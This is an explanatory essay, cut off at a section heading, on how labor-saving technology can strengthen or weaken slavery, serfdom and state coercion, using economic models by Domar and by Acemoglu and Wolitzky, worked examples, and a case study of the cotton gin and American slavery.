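# When labor-saving technology strengthens coercive institutions

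## The question and the terms it needs

Labor-saving technology is any technology that reduces the human work needed for a given output, from the water mill to the washing machine. Coercive institutions, such as slavery and serfdom, obtain human work by force. Labor-saving technology has sometimes reduced forced labor, as one would expect, since an owner with a machine has less use for captives. At other times, owners who bought machines went on to buy more people. The best-known example is the cotton gin, which made enslaved people in the American South more profitable to own.

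The subject is large because the threat of force lay behind most labor transactions for most of human history (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011, *The Economics of Labor Coercion*). The question also applies to rulers. A government that can run its mines, offices and police with fewer people needs less from its subjects, so it may leave them alone, or it may find them easier to coerce. AI that could do most of the work people now do would raise the question in its broadest form.

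### The old hope that machines would end bondage

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle imagined tools that worked by themselves. If the shuttle could weave unaided, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." But Aristotle was defending slavery, and he limited the point straight away. In his view, slaves served the master's daily life rather than making goods such as cloth, so a self-moving loom would not remove the need for them. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx recalls a more hopeful ancient writer, the Greek poet Antipater, who welcomed the water mill as the liberator of slave women.

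By the eighteenth century, the argument that slavery wasn't useful rested on its cost. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, quotes the philosopher David Hume's argument that a master has to feed and clothe a slave just as he does a hired servant, has also paid to buy him, and never gets as much work out of him through fear of punishment as he would get from a servant through fear of dismissal. Adam Smith turned this into a general law in *Of the Different Progress of Opulence in Different Nations*, the third book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he called slaves' work "the dearest of any" because a person who can own nothing has no reason to do more than he must.

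Smith thought that people love to domineer and would keep slaves wherever the law allowed it and the work could bear the expense, so he did not infer that slavery would die out. Sugar could bear the expense easily, tobacco less so, and corn apparently not at all. An invention that made a crop more profitable would therefore also make slavery easier to afford, which is a problem for the hopeful view. Garrett adds, from Smith's lectures, that slaveholders kept much of their wealth in slaves and that Smith expected the slaveholders to revolt before they gave it up.

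Some American politicians were more optimistic. At the Philadelphia Convention on 22 August 1787, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut advised the delegates to leave slavery alone, because with a growing population "poor laborers will be so plenty as to render slaves useless." Ellsworth was relying on cheap labor, not machines. Later predictions relied on steam power. *Revolution by Steam*, an article in the Spectator in April 1859, expected steam-driven cultivation to settle the slavery question in the cotton fields. Thomas Ewbank's pamphlet *Inorganic forces ordained to supersede human slavery*, published in New York the following year, stated a similar belief in its title.

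The Spectator reasoned that a man in charge of a costly machine needs training and earns his employer's respect. It doubted, on openly racist grounds, that Black workers could reach that standard, and it wrote that if they could not, they must "make way, disappear, be extinguished". The cheerful forecast therefore implied a bleak one, because an owner who no longer needs a captive's work has no economic reason to hold him or to feed him.

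In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) argued that technological progress can weaken or strengthen bondage, and that much depends on the kind of technology. The traditional belief was that bondage should fade because free workers are better motivated than slaves and their advantage grows as capital and technology advance. Domar reasoned that a slaveholder gains from switching to free labor only if a free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost, which is the free wage minus the slave's keep. Progress raises the extra output, but it also tends to raise free wages, while the slave's keep need not change. Either effect can be larger, so the result can't be known in advance. Domar thought the cotton gin had favored slavery, and that a shift from crops to sheep in medieval England might have weakened serfdom by leaving landowners with more workers than they needed.

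Marx held the opposite view of machinery. He described it as a paradox that the most powerful instrument for shortening labor becomes the surest way of placing "every moment of the labourer's time" at the capitalist's disposal. He argued that the owner makes his remaining workers work longer hours, while displaced workers have to take whatever terms they can get. These were wage workers, so much of what he describes involves need rather than force. His chapter also suggests that machinery alone did not determine working hours. Working-class revolt made Parliament shorten the working day, and when Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven in 1844, output did not fall.

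### Force and what it costs

Coercion means using force or the threat of force to make people accept work, terms or rule that they would otherwise refuse. The standard definition for work comes from Article 2 of the International Labour Organization's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930), which covers any work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" if the person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The treaty exempts military conscription, normal civic duties, convict labor under public control, emergency work and minor communal services. These exemptions reflect what governments were willing to tolerate, but the exempted work is still exacted under threat of a penalty. A conscript who digs a trench because the alternative is prison is also working under coercion.

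If a laundry owner takes on ten migrants and locks up their passports, so that anyone who walks out risks arrest, the owner is coercing them. A coercive institution is a larger and longer-lasting arrangement that rests on coercion and is backed by law or organized force. Slavery, serfdom and police states qualify. A law that forbade migrants to change employers, with police to bring back those who tried, would also qualify.

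A laundry worker's outside option is what she could get by leaving, perhaps a job at the hotel across the street. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account, coercion reduces the value of this option by the amount of harm an employer can do to a worker who refuses him. The tools they list include guns, guards, confiscated identity documents, friendly courts and political connections.

The return to coercion is what an owner or ruler gains from forcing people to work, before subtracting the cost of forcing them. If free laundry workers earn $5 an hour and a captive worker's food and bed cost $3 an hour, the return is $2 an hour. The cost of coercion is what the owner spends on watching, holding and punishing people, plus the risk of prosecution. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that this cost depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology. For example, a cheap security camera lowers it, and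 an honest labor inspector raises it. A new technology can change the return, the cost or both.

### Mechanizing one step, then two

The laundry example can also show why a labor-saving machine might make captives more valuable. Each basket takes an hour of washing and an hour of ironing, and customers pay $10 for it. Ten people working by hand finish five baskets an hour, worth $50, so competing laundries can pay free workers at most $5 an hour each. If an owner instead forces ten people to work and spends $3 an hour on each person's keep, he gains $20 an hour before the cost of guarding them. If guarding them costs $25 an hour, he is better off hiring free workers.

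Now a machine does the washing for $2 a basket, which halves the labor each basket needs. All ten people iron, so the shop finishes ten baskets an hour and has $80 left after paying $20 for the machine. Rival laundries with the same machine will bid for ironers until the wage is close to $8 an hour. The return to coercion is now $50 an hour, twice the cost of guarding, so the machine has made it profitable to hold captives.

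Then a second machine becomes available that does the ironing, also for $2 a basket. A person who irons by hand now saves the owner $2 an hour but costs $3 to keep, so nobody would hold her for her work.

| | Baskets an hour | Highest wage a free worker could get | Return to coercion, ten people | After $25 for guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 5 | $5 | $20 | −$5 |
| Washing mechanized | 10 | $8 | $50 | $25 |
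| Both steps mechanized | 10 | $2 | −$10 | −$35 |

A technology is a complement to coerced labor when it makes coerced people's remaining work more valuable, and a substitute when it does their work instead. A washing machine is a substitute for people who wash clothes and a complement to people who iron them, so the same machine can be either, depending on which work remains and who does it.

The result also depends on demand, free workers' wages and the cost of substitutes. Customers have to want the extra baskets, because if the price falls below $7, ironers are worth less than they were before the machine arrived. Free workers' wages also have to rise. As Ellsworth points out, an owner has no reason to bother with guards where many unemployed people will iron for $3. Ironing machinery can compete with captives only if it costs no more than $5.50 a basket, which is what it costs to keep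 and guard a captive.

Economists who study AI and jobs have analyzed both parts of this for free workers. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model production in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the everyday example of a cook who follows only most of the recipe, which nobody wants. When a machine takes over some tasks in such a job, the worker has more time for the others, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise. A free worker may collect part of that gain, but a captive cannot bargain for it, so the owner keeps it.

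The size of the gain depends on how scarce labor remains at the unmechanized step. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, treats the tasks that machines cannot yet do as a bottleneck that loosens when displaced workers can move into those tasks quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which machines eventually take over every task and production runs entirely on capital, as in the laundry with both machines.

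### Work and obedience

Extracting work from people and keeping power over them are separate purposes. The laundry owner wants ironed shirts. A government that jails a newspaper editor usually wants to silence him and frighten other editors, and has no use for his labor. The ILO's *Abolition of Forced Labour Convention* (1957) lists the two purposes separately. One clause of its first article bans forced labor as a means of "political coercion or education", and another bans it as a way to mobilize labor for economic development. Institutions often have both purposes. A prison camp can mine coal and frighten the opposition, and a planter may want sugar and, if Smith was right, the pleasure of giving orders.

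A single technology can reduce the need for forced labor while making it easier to control people. For example, a state that drafts clerks to read and sort letters can let them go once software does the work. The same software can read every letter for the censor, a job that would otherwise need an enormous staff. Anyone who counted only forced laborers would record an improvement, even though the state's control over what people write had increased.

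The two purposes also affect each other. People whose work a ruler needs can threaten to withhold it, and the 1957 treaty prohibits using forced labor to punish strikers. A machine that does the work frees people from being forced to do it, but it also means they can no longer threaten to withhold it.

### Kinds of evidence

A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The small laundry model shows that a labor-saving machine could strengthen coercion, but it gives no reason to think that any actual owner behaved this way. Domar compared an untested model to "a detective story without an end". His own hypothesis, which tied serfdom to scarce labor, fitted Russia well but not England, where labor became scarce after the Black Death and serfdom did not return. He needed politics to explain why.

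Case histories like these can trace an invention through prices, account books and laws, and show how owners responded to it. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Scientific American's *Labor-Saving Machinery and Co-Operative Labor*, an old editorial, defended machinery against the charge that it weakened labor, partly by observing that slavery and serfdom were nearly extinct. Machines may have contributed to that decline, but abolition laws and wars would have produced the same pattern even if machines had not.

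A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a plague or a jump in a world price, to separate cause from coincidence. If the event hits some districts much harder than others that were otherwise similar, researchers can compare what owners did in each. The result is most reliable for that place and event. Many such events change the price of a crop or the supply of workers but not the machinery, so applying the result to a new technology requires a further inference. Cross-country statistics cover many more governments but provide weaker evidence of cause, because the effects of a country's oil, police and political history are hard to separate.

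Studies of AI already in use can measure the technology directly, for example by comparing a police force's camera purchases with the protests that follow. But they cover only a few years, and the systems they examine still need many people to run them. There are no observed cases of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people are now paid or forced to do, including administration and security work. Readers can still check whether the conclusions of arguments about it follow, and whether each assumed step, such as a ruler no longer depending on soldiers, resembles anything in the historical record.

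## Economic models of forced labor

The laundry example assumed a fixed cost of guarding captives and covered only whether holding them would be profitable. Economists who model forced labor also study how much force an employer will use, and how that changes when workers become more productive or find somewhere better to go. Most of their work builds on either Domar's argument, which requires little more than arithmetic, or Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which requires some calculus.

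### Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work

Domar wanted to explain why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. He took his account from the historian V. O. Kliuchevsky. Moscow was fighting long wars on its western and southern borders and could not support its army from taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. Many peasants then left for newly conquered land in the east and southeast, and landowners competed for the ones who stayed. The soldiers pressed the government for help, and it gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

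Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) uses a simple model with only land and labor. Good land is available everywhere, and each extra worker adds the same amount to the harvest, say 100 bushels a year. A landowner has to pay a hired man 100 bushels, because the man could grow that much on his own farm, so the landowner gains nothing by hiring him.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. Free land and free peasants produce a country of family farms, such as the American North. When land is scarce, landowners can live off free peasants, because peasants without land have to pay rent or work for wages. But when land is free, landowners can live without working only if somebody stops the peasants from leaving. If a serf's family grows 100 bushels and can survive on 50, the landowner can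 take the other 50.

Besides giving the landowners legal title to all the land, the government has to abolish the peasants' right to move. As long as peasants can move from one estate to another, landowners bid against each other for workers and the wage climbs back toward 100.

Domar could not explain why a government would end peasants' freedom. He treated politics as an outside factor, which he admitted "seriously weakens the effectiveness of my model". If the government does nothing, free land produces free farmers. Serfdom can also outlast free land, or start without it, as it did in the Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century. Domar could not say whether a fall in population would help peasants, since it raises free peasants' earnings but also gives landowners more reason to end their freedom. He still expected free land and bondage to go together on average, as the Dutch scholar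 Herman Nieboer had found in 1900.

The American South fitted the hypothesis easily, but the North also had plenty of land, and Domar wrote in his 1969 draft that he did not see why Northerners had not used slaves in large numbers. The evidence from colonial Paraguay is also mixed. In *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights on Labor Resources*, Pastore agrees that scarce labor and abundant land contributed to forced labor there, but finds that officials and private owners played different roles than Domar predicted. He proposes explaining the political side as well, by treating rights over other people's labor as something people compete for.

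### When an owner would free a slave

Domar put his comparison of free and slave labor into a formula. If a free worker produces Pf and a slave Ps, the free wage is Wf and a slave's subsistence costs Ws, an owner who cares only about profit will refuse to free his slaves unless

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws.

Suppose a free worker produces 120 a year and is paid 60, while a slave produces 100 and costs 30 in subsistence. The free worker produces 20 more but costs 30 more, so the owner prefers to use a slave. Now suppose better tools raise both workers' output and the free wage by half, while subsistence still costs 30. The free worker now produces 180 and the slave 150, a difference of 30, but the free worker's wage of 90 is 60 more than the slave's subsistence. The owner's advantage from using a slave has grown from 10 a year to 30, so he has a stronger reason not to switch to free labor.

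The owner's choice in this example depends mostly on the wage. If the tools had raised both products by half and left the wage at 60, both differences would be 30 and the owner would have no preference. The owner would switch to free labor if a technology that only free workers used well raised their product to 140 and changed nothing else.

Population growth can have the same effect without any invention. If more people compete for work and the wage falls to 45, a free worker costs only 15 more than a slave and still produces 20 more. Domar wrote that slaves in a society without technological progress "become free provided they stay poor," and he thought the end of slavery was more certain there than in a society with technological progress.

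The subsistence figure includes medical care and the extra supervision that slaves need, so more expensive guarding also favors free labor. Domar wrote that the cotton gin had made slavery more profitable but did not work out which of the four quantities it had changed. He added that American planters must have used better techniques and more capital than Latin American or Russian landowners, yet they defended slavery much more zealously.

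His footnote on slave prices suggests one reason for the zeal. In a working slave market, the price of a slave approaches the present value of the slave's future output, minus upkeep. In the example above, a slave's yearly surplus rises from 70 to 120, so at 10 percent interest the price would rise from 700 to 1,200 if the surplus continued indefinitely. People who already owned slaves when the tools arrived would collect the whole gain. Later buyers would earn only about the ordinary rate of interest, but abolition would cost them everything they had paid.

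Lagerlöf (2002), in *The Roads To and From Serfdom*, starts from the observation that slavery is most common at intermediate stages of agricultural development and rarer among both hunter-gatherers and more advanced farming societies. He explains this pattern with a growth model in which land and labor produce output. In a later version, *Slavery and other property rights* (2006), slavery means that an elite owns people as well as land and must pay to guard them.

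### How much force an employer buys

Domar's owner either holds slaves or does not. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer also chooses how much force to use. Chance or capture has brought him together with one worker. He has a project that yields x units of output if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each unit sells at a price P. Events then run in this order:

1. The employer buys an amount of force, g, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns". It costs him ηχ(g). The function χ rises ever more steeply, and η is higher where law or technology makes force expensive.
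2. At the same time he offers a contract, which states what the worker will receive or suffer after a success and after a failure.
3. She accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets ū − g, which is her outside option ū minus the harm he does her before she escapes.
4. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, which is a number between 0 and 1 and also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs her c(a).

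The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard she tried. She has no money, so he cannot fine her.

The best contract for him pays her only after success and punishes her only after failure. The gap between the two outcomes has to equal c′(a), the cost to her of slightly more effort, or she would choose a different effort. The contract as a whole has to be worth ū − g to her, because she would refuse anything less and he has no reason to offer more. Putting both conditions into his expected profit gives

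Pxa − a(1 − a)c′(a) − ac(a) − aū + ag − ηχ(g).

Guns appear only in the last two terms. One more unit of guns adds a to his profit and costs him ηχ′(g), so he stops buying at the point where

χ′(g) = a/η.

An extra unit of guns makes refusal one unit worse for the worker, so the employer can cut her pay for success by one unit and she will still accept. He pays her only when she succeeds, so his expected saving is a, the probability of success. The extra unit saves him 0.5 if she succeeds half the time and 0.9 if she succeeds nine times in ten. Since more effort makes success more likely, an employer who wants a lot of effort gains more from force. Force also reduces what he must pay for effort, so effort and coercion are complements, meaning that more of either makes the other more worthwhile.

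This implies Acemoglu and Wolitzky's Proposition 2, that effort and coercion both rise with productivity x and price P, and fall when the outside option ū improves or force becomes more expensive. They call the influence of the price the labor demand effect and the influence of ū the outside option effect.

In the model, the outside option effect leads an employer to use fewer guns against a worker who has somewhere good to go, although one might expect him to need more to hold her. Because such a worker is expensive to satisfy, the employer settles for less effort from her. She then succeeds less often, so he pays her less often and guns save him less money.

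### A worked example

The size of these effects depends on the cost functions. A convenient choice is c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a for effort and χ(g) = g²/2 for guns. The condition for guns then becomes g = a/η, and the employer's profit simplifies to

a(Px − ū + g) + a ln(1 − a) − ηg²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero and substituting a/η for g gives

Px − ū = a/(1 − a) − ln(1 − a) − a/η.

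The table shows the solution for four cases. The fifth case, in which the employer dictates effort, follows a different rule and is discussed below. The worker's welfare is ū − g, because accepting the contract is worth exactly as much to her as refusing it.

| Case | Px | ū | η | Effort a | Guns g | Worker's welfare ū − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
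| More valuable output | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| More valuable output and a better outside option | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Cheaper force | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Employer dictates effort | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

If a technology only raises the value of a success from 2.0 to 3.6, the worker loses two-thirds of her welfare. This resembles the washing machine example, except that the employer now also buys more force because the worker has become more valuable. If the technology also raises her outside option to 1.2, she ends up better off than before, although the employer still uses more force than in the baseline. The amount of force employers use is therefore a poor guide to workers' welfare.

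A fall in the cost of force does the worker the most harm. Her welfare drops below zero, but she still accepts the contract because refusing it would leave her even worse off.

Her pay is also a poor guide to her welfare. When output becomes more valuable, her expected pay rises from about 0.50 to 0.90, but she also works harder and faces a substantial punishment when she fails, so she is worse off overall. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to reinterpret a well-known finding by the historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, that slaves in the American South were productive and received incomes close to those of comparable free workers. Fogel and Engerman thought slavery might have been efficient. In the model, high pay and high output are compatible with a system that hurts workers more than it benefits owners, because owners spend part of what they gain from force on using it.

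Proposition 2 may not hold when the contract doesn't punish failure, because the rule g = a/η no longer applies. The baseline contract is close to this case, with a punishment worth only 0.01. If guns cost twice as much (η = 2), the employer does best by paying for success and withholding pay after failure. Solving his problem directly then gives guns of 0.36. Raising only ū from 0.8 to 1.0 increases guns to 0.43, and raising only Px from 2.0 to 2.4 reduces them to 0.32. Both effects are the opposite of those in the proposition.

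A large bonus for success already helps to keep the worker from leaving, so the employer uses guns only to make up the difference. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat this situation as arising only at isolated parameter values, but in this example it occurs across a whole range. Their result is more reliable where force is cheap and workers' alternatives are bad, as under slavery, than where an employer puts a little pressure on workers whose alternatives are almost good enough to leave for.

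### If the employer could see all the work

Acemoglu and Wolitzky briefly discuss an employer who can dictate effort, mainly to show how much their results depend on effort being hidden. Such an employer does not need a bonus for success. He tells the worker how hard to work and pays her just enough to make her accept. An extra unit of guns now saves him a full unit of pay, whether or not the project succeeds, so the condition for guns becomes

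χ′(g) = 1/η.

Since a is always below 1, he buys more guns than before at the same cost of force. In the baseline, guns double from 0.50 to 1.00 and the worker's welfare falls from 0.30 to −0.20. Her effort rises from 0.50 to 0.67, the level at which the disutility of a little more effort would equal the output it adds.

The employer's choice of guns also no longer depends on ū or P. A better outside option still helps the worker one for one, but it doesn't make the employer use less force. This implies that a technology that made work fully visible could increase coercion even if it didn't help guards catch runaways. Hidden effort gives a worker some protection because her employer has to leave her some reward for working.

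Research on ancient slavery supports the idea that masters treated slaves better when the slaves' work was hard to check. In *Slavery and Freedom*, Dari-Mattiacci describes how Roman masters usually used physical punishment for simple manual tasks and rewards for complex tasks that required thought and initiative. Some slaves used their rewards to buy their freedom. In a later article, *Slavery and Information* (2013), he finds that slaves whose work was hard to observe were more likely to be freed, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world. A device that made such work easy to check would remove one of the master's reasons for freeing slaves.

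A camera can show how many hours a scribe spends at his desk, but not whether he copied the text correctly. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that needs mainly effort from work that needs care, and argues that the benefits and drawbacks of supervision and pain differ between the two. He thought it psychologically difficult to motivate care through punishment.

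Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for why slavery is rarer in careful work. A worker who learns a skill useful only to her present employer becomes more valuable to him, so he coerces her more. She is better off not learning it, and may even gain from sabotaging his equipment. A skill she could use elsewhere improves her outside option, which gives her extra reason to learn it. Watching her work would not by itself remove either incentive.

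### From one employer to a whole market

So far P and ū have been fixed. In a whole economy both depend on what other employers do, and a runaway may simply end up with another employer who uses force. If γ is the probability of that, ũ is what she would earn outside the coercive sector and G is the average amount of guns, her outside option is

ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]G.

Each one-unit increase in employers' average guns lowers every worker's outside option by one unit if half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, and by four units if four in five do. Each employer who arms himself therefore makes it cheaper for other employers to hold their workers.

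This version of the model can also settle the disagreement over labor scarcity. When workers are scarce, less output reaches the market and its price rises, which makes each worker's effort more valuable and encourages coercion, as Domar expected. But scarcity also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which improves workers' outside options and discourages coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that scarcity increases coercion only if it raises the price of output more than it raises workers' outside options. They suggest this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew in the east, where towns were few and weak.

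The end of slavery in the Caribbean gives some support to the outside option effect. On islands where freed slaves could find work outside the plantations, sugar exports fell sharply, according to a column on VoxEU. On Antigua and Barbados, where geography limited the alternatives, plantations continued to prosper.

Allen, Chen and Naidu find signs of a similar influence in the United States. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (2025) uses individual records from 1860 to show that where enslaved people lived, and how much they earned for their owners, correlated strongly with farm productivity, disease and ease of escape. The pattern for free workers was different. In the paper's model, slaveholders assign enslaved people to the most profitable work, force them to work more than they would choose to, and keep the proceeds.

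An employer who alone becomes more productive coerces more. In the market version, when all employers become more productive, their extra output also lowers the price and makes effort less valuable, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky get no clear prediction for a general rise in productivity. An innovation is more likely to strengthen coercion in a crop with a large world market, where extra output barely moves the price, than in one that only the local town buys.

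Scarce labor also makes spending on force riskier if employers have to build the fences and pay the guards before they know whether they will have workers to hold. In that version of the model, the effective cost of force is η/L, where L is the probability that an employer finds a worker. Halving L doubles the cost, so abundant labor encourages coercion even if prices and outside options stay the same.

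Employers can also choose which technology to adopt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that an employer who can use force invests more than one who cannot in anything that raises a worker's productivity when she works for him by more than it raises her outside option. A machine that works only on his estate does this. Training that other employers would pay for may not, and he has no reason to provide it if it raises her outside option more than her productivity.

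### Competition, collusion and the cost of hiring

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers do not compete for workers. Once an employer has a worker, he only has to keep her from running away. This assumption is reasonable for captured slaves and for serfs whom the law ties to an estate. It also fits many present-day cases in which recruiters lure people to a plantation or mine with false promises and then refuse to let them go. It fits badly where employers can bid for each other's workers, because a technology that made those workers more valuable would then raise their wages.

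*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* (Conning 2004) turned Domar's hypothesis into a model of a whole farming economy. The result depends on how scarce labor is, the technology, and who owns the land at the start. Large landowners in this model can have enough market power to push rents up and wages down.

*Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane, 2005) gives a simplified numerical version in which two landlords own 80 percent of the land, and 80 peasant households own the rest and supply all the manual labor. If everyone competes, each landlord earns 19 units, about 95 percent of it from the value of his land. If the amount of land grows but the number of workers does not, wages rise, rents fall and the landlords lose income.

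Landlords could respond by enslaving half the peasants. In this example, they gain from doing so when there are more than about 1.25 units of land per unit of labor, before counting the cost of guards. Below that ratio, they do better with free tenants. Slavery has a cost here that Domar did not consider. A master can force a slave to dig but not to use his skill at managing a farm, so a landlord who enslaves skilled farmers gives up the higher rents they would have paid as tenants.

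A landlord may not need slavery if he can collude with other landlords. Conning and Kevane also work out a case in which two landlords agree not to deal with each other's peasants. To rent a plot, a peasant must pay a tribute and work on the landlord's fields. The landlord sets the tribute so high that the peasant is barely better off than he would be on his own small plot. Every peasant signs voluntarily, and each landlord's income rises from 19 to 32.65. The arrangement is fragile because either landlord could gain by renting to the other's peasants. Serfdom solved that problem for landlords by limiting peasants' right to move. The example also shows why abolishing forced labor may do little for workers if the same few people own most of the land and can still agree not to compete for labor.

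Denmark passed a law of this kind in 1733, when it reintroduced serfdom and severely limited rural people's freedom to work outside the place where they were born. *Monopsony Power and Wages* draws on the archives of Danish estates to compare farmhands' wages with those of other groups. It finds evidence that the restrictions gave employers more power over wages and reduced them.

Suresh Naidu, one of the economists behind the model of American slavery in 1860, has pointed out that free labor can be costly even when workers' outside options are poor. The reason is monopsony, an employer's power to cut pay without losing all his workers. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* uses the example of an employer who would lose 5 percent of his workers if he cut wages by 1 percent. By the same ratio, if he employs 100 people at $5 an hour and needs five more, he has to raise everyone's pay to $5.05.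 His hourly wage bill rises from $500 to $530.25, so each new worker costs him $6.05 an hour.

The gap between what a new worker costs and what he earns is larger if workers respond less to pay. Suppose an employer with 100 workers at $5 an hour has to raise wages by 5 percent to attract five more. Each new worker earns $5.25 an hour but adds $10.25 to the wage bill, because the other 100 also get the raise. This can happen where nobody has a good alternative, for example because the remaining candidates live far away or particularly dislike the work. An owner who buys or captures five more people does not have to give the others a raise.

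Employers may therefore still have a use for coercion where wages are low, contrary to the assumption in Ellsworth's argument about poor and plentiful laborers. *Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira 2021) identifies two other reasons to buy a slave where free workers are available to hire. The owner saves the cost of replacing workers because a slave cannot quit, and he can enforce his orders more cheaply because he can use physical punishment.

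All of these models depend on someone making force possible, but most do not model who does so. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model, each employer buys his own guns, whereas in practice sheriffs and courts carried out much of the coercion for Southern planters, and taxpayers paid part of the cost. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that their results also hold when employers use force collectively, but they assume that the law allows force. Other economists' models of why elites share political power bear on whether such laws survive.

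In Conning and Kevane's example, when landlords enslave half the peasants, the farms that the enslaved families used to work come onto the market, and both land and labor become cheaper. The farmers who remain free earn lower wages if they hire themselves out, but higher profits on their own farms. Conning and Kevane think this could help explain why small white farmers in the American South supported slavery even when they owned no slaves.

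## The cotton gin and American slavery

Domar thought the cotton gin had favored slavery but did not explain how. The explanation starts with Georgia Green Seed, the most common cotton in the colonial South apart from the coastal kinds. Its fibers (the lint) cling to fuzzy seeds. According to *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article on Teachinghistory.org, a worker needed hours to clean one pound of lint by hand. Eli Whitney's gin, invented in 1793 and patented the next year, could clean more than 50 pounds a day.

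Before Whitney's gin, planters had a simpler machine, the roller gin, for cotton with smooth seeds. The best of that cotton, Sea Island, grew well only near the coast, and planters had little success growing it inland (Olmstead and Rhode 2008, *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*). Whitney's machine made it practical to grow green-seed cotton on a large scale in the interior. The historian Angela Lakwete, whom Olmstead and Rhode cite, thinks cleaning held back production less before 1793 than most accounts suggest.

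### What the gin did and did not mechanize

Rough arithmetic suggests how the gin shifted work from cleaning cotton to picking it. Around 1801 an enslaved worker picked about 28 pounds of cotton a day, seeds included, which yielded about 7 pounds of lint. If cleaning took two hours a pound by hand, those 7 pounds needed another 14 hours of work. A gin that cleaned 50 pounds a day could keep up with seven pickers.

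The gin only cleaned cotton. Enslaved people still cleared the land, plowed, planted, weeded and picked. Some of this work later became faster. New scrapers let a worker weed about two-thirds more land a day in the 1840s, and seeding machines were common by the 1850s. But every early attempt to build a mechanical harvester failed. The economic historian Robert Gallman wrote that a field hand could raise far more cotton than he could pick, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that in the early years one person could pick only about half the acreage he or she could plant and tend. Picking took dexterity more than strength, so planters also sent children and old people into the fields.

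A planter with a gin was therefore in much the same position as the laundry owner with a washing machine. He could clean and sell whatever his pickers brought in, so another picker was worth more to him than before. In Domar's terms, the gin raised the value of what a slave produced, while there was no reason for the cost of keeping a slave to rise with it.

Slave plantations grew about 95 percent of American cotton in the 1850s, although free farmers could use the gin too. Plentiful land made free workers expensive to hire, as in Domar's model, and the law already allowed planters to buy enslaved workers instead.

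### Output, prices and forced migration

The table shows cotton output in 500-pound bales, taken from *Historical Statistics of the United States*, and the enslaved population, taken from the federal census.

| Year | Cotton output (bales) | Enslaved population |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 0.70 million |
| 1800 | 73,000 | 0.89 million |
| 1810 | 178,000 | 1.19 million |
| 1820 | 330,000 | 1.54 million |
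| 1830 | 730,000 | 2.01 million |
| 1840 | 1.35 million | 2.49 million |
| 1850 | 2.1 million | 3.20 million |
| 1860 | 3.8 million | 3.95 million |

The population figures often cited as proof of the gin's effect are weaker evidence than they look. The enslaved population grew by 23 to 33 percent in every decade, including the 1790s, when the gin was only beginning to spread. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, and most of the later growth came from births. This fairly steady growth is a poor measure of how badly planters wanted more workers.

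Prices are better evidence of the demand for enslaved workers. From 1804 to 1860, according to Olmstead and Rhode, the enslaved population grew by 2.4 percent a year and the price of a prime-age enslaved man, after inflation, rose by 1.9 percent a year. At those rates the number of enslaved people nearly quadrupled and the price of a man nearly tripled. A larger supply normally lowers a price, so planters' demand must have grown even faster than the population. Cotton became slightly cheaper over the period, so planters were paying more for workers because each one produced more cotton. Prices rose most sharply in the 1850s. The average price of an enslaved person, including children and the old, went from $377 in 1850 to $778 in 1860, according to figures in Bleakley and Rhode (2024), *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*.

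Planters also moved cotton production west. In the early 1790s American cotton grew mostly along the coast of Georgia and South Carolina. By 1839 the midpoint of production was in west-central Alabama, and by 1859 it was just inside Mississippi. The original southern states grew more than 95 percent of the crop before the shift began in the 1810s and less than a quarter of it in 1859.

Historians commonly estimate that owners and traders forced about a million enslaved people to move from the older slave states to the new cotton lands between 1790 and 1860. Some went with their owners, while traders bought many others and sold them farther south and west, often away from their families. Owners and traders had a strong economic motive. Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, find that by 1840 a cotton worker in the newer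 states produced twice as much as one in the older states. Output per worker across the cotton sector rose fourfold between 1800 and 1860, with about half of the increase coming from moving workers to more productive places and the other half from higher output in the same places.

### Four times as much cotton in a day

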